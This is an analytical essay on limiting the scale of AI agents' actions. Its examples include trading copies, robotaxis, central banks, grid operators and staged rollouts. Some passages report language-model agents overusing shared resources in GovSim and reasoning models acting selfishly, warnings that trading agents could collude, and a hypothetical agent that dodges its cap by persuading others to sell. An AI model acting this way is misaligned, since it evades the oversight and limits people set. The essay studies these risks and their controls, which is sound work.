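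Whether Kagan or Budolfson is right about our agents depends on how correlated the agents' decisions are. Suppose the threshold is 3 million shares and each agent has an even chance of selling its 4,000 shares, so that the average total is 2 million. If the agents decide independently, the standard deviation of the total is about 63,000 shares, which puts the threshold almost 16 standard deviations above the average. One agent's chance of pushing the total past the threshold is then too small to matter, as Budolfson would expect. If the correlation is 0.3, the standard deviation is about 1.1 million and the chance is about one in 1,000, the same as in Kagan's simple calculation. An agent therefore has much more reason to hold back when others are likely to act as it does.

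Some harms have no threshold and grow with the total. If harm rises with the square of total sales, each share in a small sale on top of a large total adds about twice the average harm per share, so the small size of the sale doesn't excuse the agent.

### Whether copies should choose for all

Suppose the 1,000 agents are copies of one model with the same instructions and data. If one copy decides to sell, the others probably will too. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its own choice causes. Holding back would remove just 4,000 shares from the total, so a copy may as well sell. Evidential decision theory also counts what the choice indicates about the others, so a copy should compare a world where nearly all sell with one where nearly all hold back. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, reaches the same conclusion for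 a different reason. It treats the decision as the output of a calculation that every copy performs, so a copy should choose the output it wants them all to produce.

Critics reply that having evidence about other agents' choices doesn't give an agent control over them. The argument also weakens as the copies become less alike. They serve different clients, read different messages and usually answer with some randomness. A copy that overestimates the similarity could give up a useful trade while the rest sell anyway.

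Even if each copy chooses for all of them, some can still sell. Each copy could adopt the rule "sell with a probability of 70%" and use its own random number. The total would average 2.8 million shares, with less than one chance in 3,000 of reaching 3 million. The copies wouldn't need to communicate, but they would need to know the threshold and how many of them there were. If they all used the same random number, there would be a 70% chance that they all sold together and crossed the threshold.

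A company that runs all the copies doesn't have to settle the dispute between decision theories. It writes the instructions, so it causes all 1,000 sales and should judge them as one sale of 4 million shares. A developer whose model serves many companies is in a similar position when it trains the model to respond to falling prices in a particular way. The case is harder when separate companies use unrelated models, because each controls only its own agents and has to rely on arguments like Parfit's and Kagan's.

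### Diverse models, random timing and shared budgets

Diverse models lower ρ, but apparently not by much, because they still read the same news. With Kohli's figures, replacing today's concentrated market with countless equal providers would reduce the standard deviation of the agents' average view from about 70% of one agent's to 54%. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) also describes a scenario in which different kinds of agents produce chaotic prices in an electricity market. Diversity is more useful as protection against a fault in one model. Varying the rules that agents follow seems to work better than varying the models. In Kohli's simulation, varying the rules reduced the worst falls by 65% when every agent sold in response to volatility, because the agents no longer all sold at the same level.

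Random timing spreads out the agents' actions without changing the total, so it helps only if the system recovers between actions. It is most useful to agents that cannot communicate, like the car chargers that start after a random delay. Suppose forty copies of an agent each sell 100,000 shares at a random moment in a trading day of thirteen half-hours. The average is about three sales per half-hour, but on roughly one day in three, at least one half-hour will have seven or more. A company that controls all forty copies can assign them time slots so that no half-hour has more than four sales. Slower trading also helps less when the reason to sell persists. It reduced the worst falls by 34% when Kohli's agents all sold after losses, but by only 19% when they all responded to volatility.

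A shared budget limits the total, so it works even if ρ is 1. The company sets one limit, say 2.9 million shares a day, and each copy has to claim part of it before selling. Separate caps of 2,900 shares for each of 1,000 copies would give the same guarantee but could leave much of the allowance unused. If only 500 copies wanted to sell, and each wanted to sell 4,000 shares, the shared budget would allow all 2 million sales, but separate caps would allow only 1.45 million. Separate caps also fail if the company starts another thousand copies and gives each one the same cap.

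The main drawback is that copies may rush to claim their share before the budget runs out, much as traders may rush to sell before a trading halt. The company can prevent this by collecting requests for a few minutes and then reducing them all in proportion. It also needs a plan for copies that lose contact with the system that keeps count. It could give each copy a small reserve for urgent work, as long as the reserves together stay within the budget.

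Separate companies would need a shared budget too, since the market responds to their combined sales. But rivals that agree on how much each may trade look like a cartel, so an exchange or regulator would probably have to run it. The companies might also refuse to reveal their clients' trades. Kohli proposes a way to add up trades across companies that reveals only the total, with random noise added to protect individuals. In the simulation, a cap based on this noisy total worked as well as one based on exact figures when the agents served 10 million clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the cap reduced the worst falls by 24% instead of 41%, and the noise triggered it on an extra 23% of days.

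## What is lost when agents hold back

According to P6, the harm a cap prevents exceeds the benefit lost. Most of the large actions described so far went wrong, which makes P6 look easier to satisfy than it is. Many large actions do good in proportion to their size, and some work only if they are large. An agent can also do harm by stopping.

### Benefits that grow with scale

A driverless taxi is an agent in a complex system, city traffic, and its operator's footprint is the whole fleet. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This is an 82% reduction, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less common, with 55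 fewer in total.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reached a similar result by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the official report of each crash from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. The injury figure is based on only 14 Waymo crashes, so the true reduction could be from 68% to 89%.

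Both comparisons have weaknesses. Waymo raised the injury rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of crashes that police never hear about. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The figures cover surface streets in cities with little snow, and Waymo hasn't driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths alone. Teoh and colleagues also found that about half of the Waymo cars in their sample of crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated fell by the same 82%, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

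Waymo's estimated safety benefit also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures count different crashes, but they also use different comparison groups. IIHS used drivers from the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo adjusted for the busier streets where its cars mostly drive. Vehicle age explains little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. In an insurance study described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than even the latest human-driven models.

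To estimate what a cap on the fleet would cost, let M be the number of miles it removes, in millions, h the human injury-crash rate, w Waymo's rate and s the share of Waymo's miles that replace human driving. The number of injury crashes that the cap leaves unprevented is

M(sh − w)

Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so its fleet now drives about 200 million miles a year. The table shows what would be lost each year if a cap halved that mileage, depending on where the missing miles would have been driven.

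| Location of the lost miles | All would have replaced human driving | Half would have |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all cities | 310 | 120 |
| San Francisco | 600 | 270 |
| Los Angeles | 160 | 40 |
| Phoenix | 140 | 40 |

If less than 18% of its miles replaced human driving, the average fleet would add injury crashes, because most of its passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a train or stayed at home. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit. Many Waymo passengers would otherwise have hired a professional driver, and there is no good public data on how often those drivers crash.

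A fleet cap is hard to justify by the risk of bad driving alone, unless a fault could last much longer than a day or someone could take control of the cars. One faulty software update could affect every car at once, and the fleet drives about 550,000 miles a day. If an update made the cars a hundred times as dangerous as human drivers for a whole day, they would have about 200 injury crashes. A cap that halved the fleet would avoid about 100 of those, but it would leave 310 crashes unprevented every year if all the lost miles would have replaced human driving.

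### Actions that work only if they are large

In the summer of 2012, investors feared that Spain and Italy might abandon the euro. They demanded higher interest on those countries' bonds, which made the debts harder to repay and the fears more reasonable. Draghi and Constâncio (2012), in *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)*, said the European Central Bank (ECB) would stand ready to buy such countries' bonds, with no limit set in advance. Mario Draghi, the bank's president, called the situation a "bad equilibrium", in which expectations fulfil themselves.

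A modest limit on purchases could have defeated the programme's purpose. Suppose nervous investors hold €300 billion of bonds and the bank promises to buy up to €100 billion. Because the money may run out, each investor has a reason to sell first. The bank could spend the full €100 billion without calming the panic. If it promises to buy any amount, nobody needs to hurry. The ECB never bought any bonds under the programme, yet the interest rate on Spain's ten-year debt fell from about 7.5% in late July, when Draghi first hinted at the plan, to just over 5% at the end of the year.

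Agence Europe's *Draghi says OMT programme is reassuring the markets* (2012) reported in October that the ECB credited its pledge to buy bonds with calming investors. The ECB was judging its own policy, and European governments were setting up a rescue fund at the same time. A journalist at the press conference pointed out that the bank had already spent more than €200 billion on bonds without the effect it wanted. Draghi denied that the earlier purchases had failed and said the new ones differed mainly in the conditions attached.

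A large action that falls short of the threshold can be worse than doing nothing. In September 1992, the Bank of England spent billions from its foreign reserves to hold up the pound, then gave up the same day. The Bank could run out of the German marks it was spending, whereas the ECB can create euros.

In March 2020, investors who needed cash were selling even US government bonds, and the dealers who normally buy them had little room for more. On 15 March the US Federal Reserve announced purchases of at least $700 billion of government and mortgage bonds. The selling continued, and on 23 March the Fed promised to buy as much as necessary. For several days it bought about $75 billion of government bonds a day. If investors want to sell $60 billion a day more than dealers can take, buying $20 billion a day leaves a backlog that grows by $40 billion a day. The threshold was less sharp than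 in 2012, since smaller purchases would still have helped some sellers.

Texas offers the clearest example, because the size of the power shortage determined how much demand operators had to cut. In the early hours of 15 February 2021, freezing weather was shutting down power stations faster than operators could reduce demand. Operators ordered two cuts of 1,000 MW, but the frequency kept dropping and went below 59.4 Hz. After nine minutes below that level, more generators would have disconnected to protect themselves. Further cuts brought the frequency back up in a little over four minutes, and by that evening the cuts totaled about 20,000 MW. If operators had cut only half as much as the shortage required, the frequency would have continued to fall, and the whole grid might have been without power for weeks.

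The institutions in these cases had clear roles, and they understood some parts of the system much better than others.

| Institution | Authority | What it understood | What it did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | Its treaty mandate for stable prices, though critics disputed that this covered the purchases | Fear was raising interest rates, and it could create the money to answer that fear | How much it would have to buy |
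| Federal Reserve | US law lets it buy government bonds | Dealers lacked room, and purchases would relieve them | How much investors would sell |
| Texas grid operator | Grid rules let it order cuts in demand | How a shortage of power lowers the frequency | Which cuts would disconnect equipment that supplied gas to power stations |

None of them could forecast the whole system, but they knew which way their actions would push it and could watch interest rates or frequency and adjust. Like a central bank unsure how long inflation will last, they also risked more by doing too little than by doing too much. Their ignorance of the full effects didn't make a small action wise, which is a serious problem for a cap that depends only on P1.

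This doesn't mean a private agent should decide for itself when an emergency justifies exceeding its cap. The pension fund's agent can't create money, and if it buys shares to stop a panic, it may run out of cash halfway, like the Bank of England. Even the ECB, which set no limit on the amount it could buy, accepted other limits. Its *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) restricted the purchases mainly to bonds with one to three years left to run, and only to countries that had accepted a rescue programme. The ECB could stop buying if a country broke the programme's terms.

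The Texas cuts also did great damage. More than four million homes lost power, many of them for days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two-thirds of them from exposure to cold. Some of the cuts switched off gas equipment, which reduced the fuel supply to power stations and deepened the shortage. Although P1 was true of the cuts, they were still better than a smaller action would have been.

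### When stopping does harm

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In uncertain cases, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests that staff fell behind.

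Waymo (2026) told California's regulators that 829 of its cars were in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service about an hour later. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have confused stops with cars. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. Emergency staff called the company's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

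Waymo adopted the confirmation rule when its fleet was much smaller. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. They can keep up with nine, but if twelve arrive each minute, the backlog grows by two a minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to answer. Each car is acting cautiously, but the shared rule sends all their requests to the same few people at once.

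Stanford CIS, a centre that studies technology and law, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the software treats each car as independent. A car that measured its footprint by the distance it drove would have recorded no footprint while it blocked the ambulance.

Yet the same evening is also evidence for a cap. With half as many cars, the staff in this example would have received six requests a minute and kept up. The useful limit would tie the number of cars to the number of people available to help them in a citywide emergency. SFCTA says Waymo declined to disclose that ratio to the city's supervisors.

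The company can also change how its cars handle uncertainty. It now marks areas without power on the cars' maps so that they request help less often, and it alerts staff when requests suddenly increase. But cars that request help less often will sometimes enter a junction when they should have waited. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes this as a choice between caution and keeping traffic moving. The better choice depends partly on how many other cars have already stopped.

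An agent that expects trouble should hold back before the trouble starts, because a car that stays in its depot blocks nobody. On 18 November 2026, Waymo reduced its Bay Area fleet ahead of a storm and then paused the service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets. An earthquake would give no such warning. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes the engineer Philip Koopman, who thinks regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

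### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing the same amount of harm. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined someone hurrying to save five people from drowning. She argued that the rescuer may leave a sixth person elsewhere to die, but may not drive over someone trapped on the road to reach the five. In both cases, five people live and one dies. If Foot is right, the harms an agent causes should count for more than the benefits it forgoes, which makes P6 easier to satisfy.

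James Rachels argued in 1975 that the distinction between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in itself. He described a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. A second man plans to do the same, but his cousin slips and hits his head first, and the man watches him drown. Rachels thought the two men equally bad. Defenders of the distinction reply that it can matter in some cases even if it doesn't matter in this one.

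People who accept the distinction still have to decide how much weight to give it. Waymo's cars are in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, while human drivers covering the same distance would be in 3.77. If every robotaxi mile replaces a human one, the distinction alone justifies a cap only if a crash involving a robotaxi counts more than 5.6 times as much as a crash it prevents. That weight seems far too high, especially since other drivers cause many of the robotaxis' crashes.

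The distinction gives less protection to anyone with a duty to act. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown can't excuse himself by saying the sea caused the death. The Texas operators would have had no better excuse if they had let the grid collapse to avoid cutting anyone off. Once someone accepts such a job, other people rely on them and stop making their own arrangements. If an agent takes over a grid operator's work, the duty passes to the agent, or at least to the company that runs it. The pension fund's agent has a duty to the fund but none to rescue the market, so it has a stronger case for holding back.

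Holding back can also count as doing harm rather than allowing it, as when the robotaxis blocked the ambulance. Who imposes a cap also matters. A company that runs fewer taxis than it could allows some crashes to happen, but a regulator who forbids it to run more is closer to someone who stops a rescuer, and needs a better reason.

### How much risk a cap has to remove

Let B be the benefit that a cap gives up each year, L the loss it is meant to prevent, and Δp the amount by which it lowers the yearly chance of that loss. The cap pays only if ΔpL is greater than B, or

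Δp > B/L

Suppose an agent that runs a city's home batteries would save customers $80 million a year with no cap. Limiting it to half as many batteries reduces the savings to $60 million, because the first batteries replace the most expensive power. The lost savings, B, are then $20 million a year. If the agent might cause a blackout that costs $2 billion, the cap has to lower the yearly chance of one by more than 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. If that chance is below 1% without the cap, the cap can't prevent enough expected damage to make up for the lost savings.

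It would take about 300 years without a blackout for the agent's record to rule out a 1% yearly risk of one. Operators can learn faster from near misses, but estimates based on them are also unstable, as Britain's grid operator found with simultaneous losses.

The size of the loss is even harder to pin down. Suppose each blackout costs at least x₀, the chance that it costs more than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), and no blackout can cost more than r times x₀. The average loss is then

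x₀[1 + (r^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)]

or x₀(1 + ln r) if α is 1. The blackout records described earlier put α between about 0.3 and 1. With x₀ at $100 million and B still at $20 million, the table shows how far the cap must lower the yearly chance of a blackout, in percentage points.

| Blackouts above ten times a given size are | Worst possible loss $10 billion | Worst possible loss $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
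| 10 times rarer | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| About 3 times rarer | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 times rarer | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The answers differ by a factor of about thirty. Which is right depends on how often the largest blackouts happen, and too few have been observed to estimate that. The moral weight given to doing harm matters much less, since giving twice the weight to a blackout that the agent causes would only halve each figure.

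Δp must also be a net figure because a cap can cause losses as well as prevent them, as Sunstein argued of precautions in general. Suppose the cap lowers the chance that the agent causes a blackout from 1.5% to 0.3% a year, but also stops the agent from preventing other blackouts that have a 0.4% chance of happening. The net reduction is 0.8 percentage points, which is too small to justify the cap if a blackout costs $2 billion. An exception for emergencies could raise the reduction to as much as 1.2 points, which would be enough for the cap to be worth its cost.

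A looser cap is easier to justify. If the savings from each extra battery fall steadily to zero at full scale, a cap at three-quarters of that scale gives up only $5 million a year. To justify that loss, it must cut the annual chance of a $2 billion blackout by 0.25 percentage points, rather than 1. The looser cap also prevents fewer blackouts, but if harm rises faster than scale, most of the danger may lie in the last quarter. With robotaxis, the losses don't shrink near full scale, since each mile given up sacrifices about as much safety as the one before. In an emergency like the one in Texas, taking only three-quarters of the necessary action could have led to the loss of the whole grid.

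## Who should set the limit and when it should rise

Three parties could set an agent's cap: the agent itself, the company that develops or deploys it, and whoever runs or regulates the system it acts in. Each knows different things. The pension fund's agent knows its own orders, and the fund knows the orders of every copy it runs. Brokers hold other investors' instructions to sell if prices fall 1%, and only a regulator could ask all the brokers how many of these instructions they hold.

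### Restraint by the agent

An agent can react faster than any person and may notice oddities in an order that the rule writers did not foresee. But its incentives come from training, and if developers reward it only for finishing tasks, holding back counts as failure.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It generally favours good judgment over strict rules, and gives the highest priority to not undermining human oversight. It asks Claude to use any power it has with restraint, to be humble about how much it can see, and to take special care before destructive actions, when a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. But it doesn't treat inaction as a safe default, and says that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'".

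Askell and colleagues think firm rules make most sense when errors would do severe harm, when the model's judgment may not be robust enough, and when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate it. An order of unprecedented size can meet all three conditions. The agent's judgment is weakest where it has no track record, and a client in a hurry has a motive to argue it out of its caution. So even a developer that prefers judgment to rules has reason to make a cap a firm rule.

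In the October 2025 version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists "controlling side effects" and "staying within bounds" among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes. OpenAI also wants agents to keep to a scope agreed with the user, which can include limits on time and spending. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. Neither company gives a number, so an agent would have to work out for itself whether controlling side effects means selling 100,000 shares or 4 million.

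*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) uses a simulation called GovSim to test whether language-model agents hold back when they share a resource. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose how much to catch and then talk, and the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 are left and the lake refills. If each takes 12, the stock is 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, too little for all five to take 12 again.

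Of the 15 models tested, the best kept the resource going for 12 months in just under 54% of runs. Agents did worse when they couldn't talk, and a greedy newcomer could disrupt a cooperating group. Agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did. This is close to how identical copies should reason under functional decision theory.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues reran GovSim in 2025 and confirmed that large models could cooperate without that prompt, while smaller ones needed it. In mixed groups, the stronger models could lead the weaker ones to take less.

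However, more reasoning does not reliably make models more restrained. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado gave models points that they could keep or put into a pool, which the researchers doubled and shared equally. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 20%. Groups with more reasoning models earned less overall.

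All these models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. The games were also easier than a real market in one important way, because the researchers told the agents how fast the fish reproduce. An agent that overfishes when it knows this rate is unlikely to show more restraint when it has to guess.

### Limits set by the developer or deployer

A company that runs many copies of an agent can add up their orders and enforce a shared budget in software that the agents can't change. Many financial firms already restrict their agents in some way. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Among the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still made, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional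 autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. A firm can belong to several of these groups.

Hall argued in 2024 that a firm's managers should answer for whatever its trading model does, including any harm caused by choosing a complex model over a simpler one. Because nobody can make such models fully predictable, he wanted every one to have built-in stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch to shut it off.

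Responsibility gives a firm more reason to prevent losses it will have to pay for than losses that fall on strangers. If selling fast saves a firm $1 million but is expected to cost other investors $3 million, the firm will sell fast unless someone can trace the damage to it and make it pay.

The company that deploys an agent often isn't the company that built the model. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members from banks, technology companies and universities discuss how little control financial firms may have over their suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. A deployer might set a cap after watching one version of a model for a year, then find that the supplier has replaced that version. The developer knows about the new version but not about the market its customer trades in.

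### When restraint hands work to rivals

A company that caps its agents may simply lose business to one that doesn't. Suppose the cap removes an amount of activity that would have done harm H. Rivals take over a share r of that activity, and each unit does k times as much harm in their hands. The net reduction in harm is

H(1 − rk)

If rivals pick up 60% of the activity and are just as careful, the cap prevents 40% of the harm. If they are twice as dangerous, rk is 1.2 and total harm rises by 20% of H.

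The pension fund's rivals can't sell its shares for it, so r is close to zero for a cap that the fund sets itself. For a broker whose clients can leave, r is much higher. Hall said that investors moving money to the best performers had already driven human traders out of high-speed trading during his career. If a cap lowers returns in most years because most years are quiet, careful firms may be driven out before a crash that would have justified their caution.

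AI developers use the same reasoning to explain why they build powerful models. Askell and colleagues write that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for safety-focused companies to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. That may be correct, but any company can make this argument, and each has an interest in believing its rivals' k is high. A company that uses it to loosen a cap should have evidence for both numbers.

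A limit that applies to everyone reduces r without anyone having to give up business. r stays above zero because trading can move to another exchange or country. Grid operators have less trouble with this because a power station can't easily connect to a different grid, which is one reason the largest-loss rule works.

### What a regulator can see

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) compares two waves of government bond sales. In autumn 2022, falling prices forced many UK pension funds to sell. In spring 2026, hedge funds sold about twice as many bonds as pension funds and insurers had sold in 2022 before the Bank stepped in, but the 2026 sales caused much less trouble. They were spread over a month, while the 2022 sales took a week and so were about twice as fast. The Bank also credits willing buyers and plentiful cash in 2026, so speed was not the only difference,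 but the comparison still supports a limit on speed. No single trader could have made this comparison, and the Bank could make it only because firms have to report their trades.

Regulators may be too strict, because people blame them for a crash but seldom notice the trades that a tight cap prevented. An exchange earns fees on volume, so it may be too lax. Both can also be slow to act.

The Bank of England's approach has changed as agents have improved. Hall's 2024 proposals were mostly for individual firms. In October 2025, he told MPs that the Bank had so far seen no systemic risk from AI in markets. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that he said the Bank would tend to take any concerns to the firms first and then to regulators. The parliamentary committee criticised this approach as "wait-and-see" in January 2026. Bruce reported that the Bank rejected this description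 in an April letter, citing its simulations and its work with other countries on AI agents.

In June, Breeden widened the question from whether each firm can control its models to whether the whole system can observe and contain what those models do together. She doubted that people could approve every action an agent takes. She also raised the possibility of building public policy objectives into agents' goals and creating safeguards that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown.

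By autumn the Bank was more worried. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Hall warned in November that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder for others to trade (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, cites recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. According to Business Quarter, the Bank still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, but wants safeguards to grow with the authority firms give them. A cap that rises in steps follows the same principle, although the Bank has not proposed any numbers.

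### Public objectives in an agent's goals

A designer could follow Breeden's suggestion by subtracting a penalty from an agent's profit whenever its trades make prices more volatile. Like other impact measures, this penalty underestimates the effect of an order that triggers instructions the agent doesn't know about.

Rewarding an agent for market stability could also make it trade on a larger scale, for example by buying heavily in a panic. Penalizing the agent for the volatility it adds is safer, because it can always avoid the penalty by trading less.

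Hall suggested something easier to check, which was to train trading models on the regulator's rule book. He borrowed the idea from Anthropic's early research on training a model to follow a written list of principles. Firms would have to repeat the training so that the model didn't forget the rules, and test whether it valued compliance or had only learned to avoid getting caught. An agent that had only learned to avoid getting caught might stay under its cap in one account while persuading someone else to sell.

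### Market-wide kill switches

Regulators can't switch off every AI trader unless they know which traders are AI. According to Business Quarter, financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom, and with what authority. Regulators would need the same records to add up all agents' footprints.

One way to enforce a shutdown is to cut off the agents' access to money. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, proposes that payment networks such as Visa and SWIFT could do this, much as they already help to enforce sanctions. The control would lie outside the agent, so it wouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

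Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium saw two problems with the switch, according to the minutes. Agents may act too quickly for people to decide in time whether to use it, and it might block payments that the financial system needs. In a separate discussion, members noted that predefined circuit breakers might suit certain high-risk uses of AI.

A kill switch removes buyers as well as sellers. Suppose that in a falling market, people and agents together want to sell 100 million shares and buy 80 million. If agents account for 70 million of the sales and 40 million of the purchases, shutting them off leaves 30 million shares for sale and buyers for 40 million, so the fall should stop. If agents account for 40 million of the sales and 60 million of the purchases, shutting them off leaves 60 million shares for sale and buyers for 20 million, and the crash gets worse. A regulator would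 need to work out within minutes which situation it was in.

Lowering every agent's cap is less drastic than shutting all the agents off, and a regulator could lower the cap for sales alone. But both are emergency measures and, like an exchange's trading halt, take effect only after something has gone wrong.

### Raising a cap in steps

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Withdrawing the file did little for those machines, because many couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction, and staff had to repair them one at a time.

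According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, its software supplied 20 pieces of information to a component that expected 21. Four earlier files of the same type had worked because none needed the missing piece. The new file did, so the software tried to read memory it shouldn't have.

CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it sent these configuration files to everyone at once. It has since adopted staged rollout for them, sending each update to a small group first and to more machines only if nothing breaks. If the faulty file had gone to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Breeden's speech cites this failure as an example of an update disrupting many firms at once, and an update to a widely used AI agent could do the same.

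A designer can start from the number of trials without a failure when deciding how long each stage should last. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is ln 20, or about 3, which gives the earlier 3/n rule. It takes 300 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, and 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%.

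The trials have to be independent, and there may be far fewer independent trials than actions. CrowdStrike's four earlier files ran on millions of computers, but each file was the same on every computer, so for this fault there had been only four trials. Four successes can't rule out a failure rate of 50%. Similarly, if an agent places 10,000 orders over 20 calm days and the danger depends on the state of the market that day, it has 20 trials, which rule out only a failure rate above about 14% of days.

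Suppose the pension fund wants to raise its agent's limit from 100,000 shares to 4 million. The table shows how long this would take with different step sizes, if each step lasts for enough clean trading days to rule out a failure rate of 14% or 1%.

| Increase at each step | Steps needed | 20 days per step (rules out 14%) | 300 days per step (rules out 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 months | 7 years |
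| 25% | 17 | 16 months | 20 years |
| 10% | 39 | 3 years | 46 years |

A fund would learn little about rare failures from a 20-day clean record, but it would hardly raise the limit at all if it demanded strong statistical evidence at every step. It therefore needs other evidence as well, such as simulations, near misses and what brokers know about waiting orders.

### Effects that appear only at scale

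A small trial would have caught the CrowdStrike fault because each computer crashed by itself. It can miss the pension fund's danger, which appears only when an order is large enough. By the square-root rule in the agent's model, an order for 1.6 million shares lowers the price by 0.8%, and an order for 3.2 million lowers it by 1.13%. If other investors' instructions all trigger when the price falls 1%, the agent can double its order size from 100,000 shares four times without triggering any of them, but the fifth doubling triggers them all. Even ten thousand independent orders for 100,000 shares would not reveal this threshold.

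Raising the limit in smaller steps helps if the instructions trigger at different prices. Some would then trigger after a fall of 0.6% or 0.7%, and the price would fall a little further than the model predicts. In the earlier formula for cascades, feedback multiplies the initial effect by 1/(1 − R), so if the model predicts a fall of 0.8% and the average fall is 1.2%, R is about one-third. The fund could then stop raising the limit, well before R came close to 1. Smaller steps don't solve the problem if every instruction triggers at the same price, since going slightly past 1% is as bad as going well past it.

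This is hard to detect because the share price also moves for other reasons. If those moves are normally 2% a day, and each order takes a day, the fund would need about 100 orders before an extra fall of 0.4% stood out.

### Early-warning signals

Some systems give other signs of trouble. As a system approaches a tipping point, it often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. If a fraction φ of each disturbance remains after one period, and new random disturbances have variance σ², the variance of the whole system is

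σ²/(1 − φ²)

When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, from 1.3σ² to 5.3σ². An operator can therefore watch for swings that grow larger and last longer, without knowing where the tipping point is.

In *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings* (2017), Pace, Carpenter and colleagues used early warning signs to control algae in a real lake. They added nutrients until the signs appeared, then stopped, and the algal bloom soon reversed. In a second lake, where they kept adding nutrients, the algae persisted. Someone raising a cap would want to do something similar. But the method worked in a system that the researchers could measure constantly and whose response to nutrients they understood well.

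There is some evidence that the method could work in power grids. Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth found in 2012 that fluctuations in grid frequency had grown larger and slower before the August 1996 blackout in western North America. The method looks less promising in markets, where Guttal and colleagues (2016) found that prices became more variable before major US stock market crashes but showed no sign of slower recovery. A crash that starts when orders hit a fixed trigger may give no warning of this kind, because the market can recover normally from every disturbance too small to reach the trigger.

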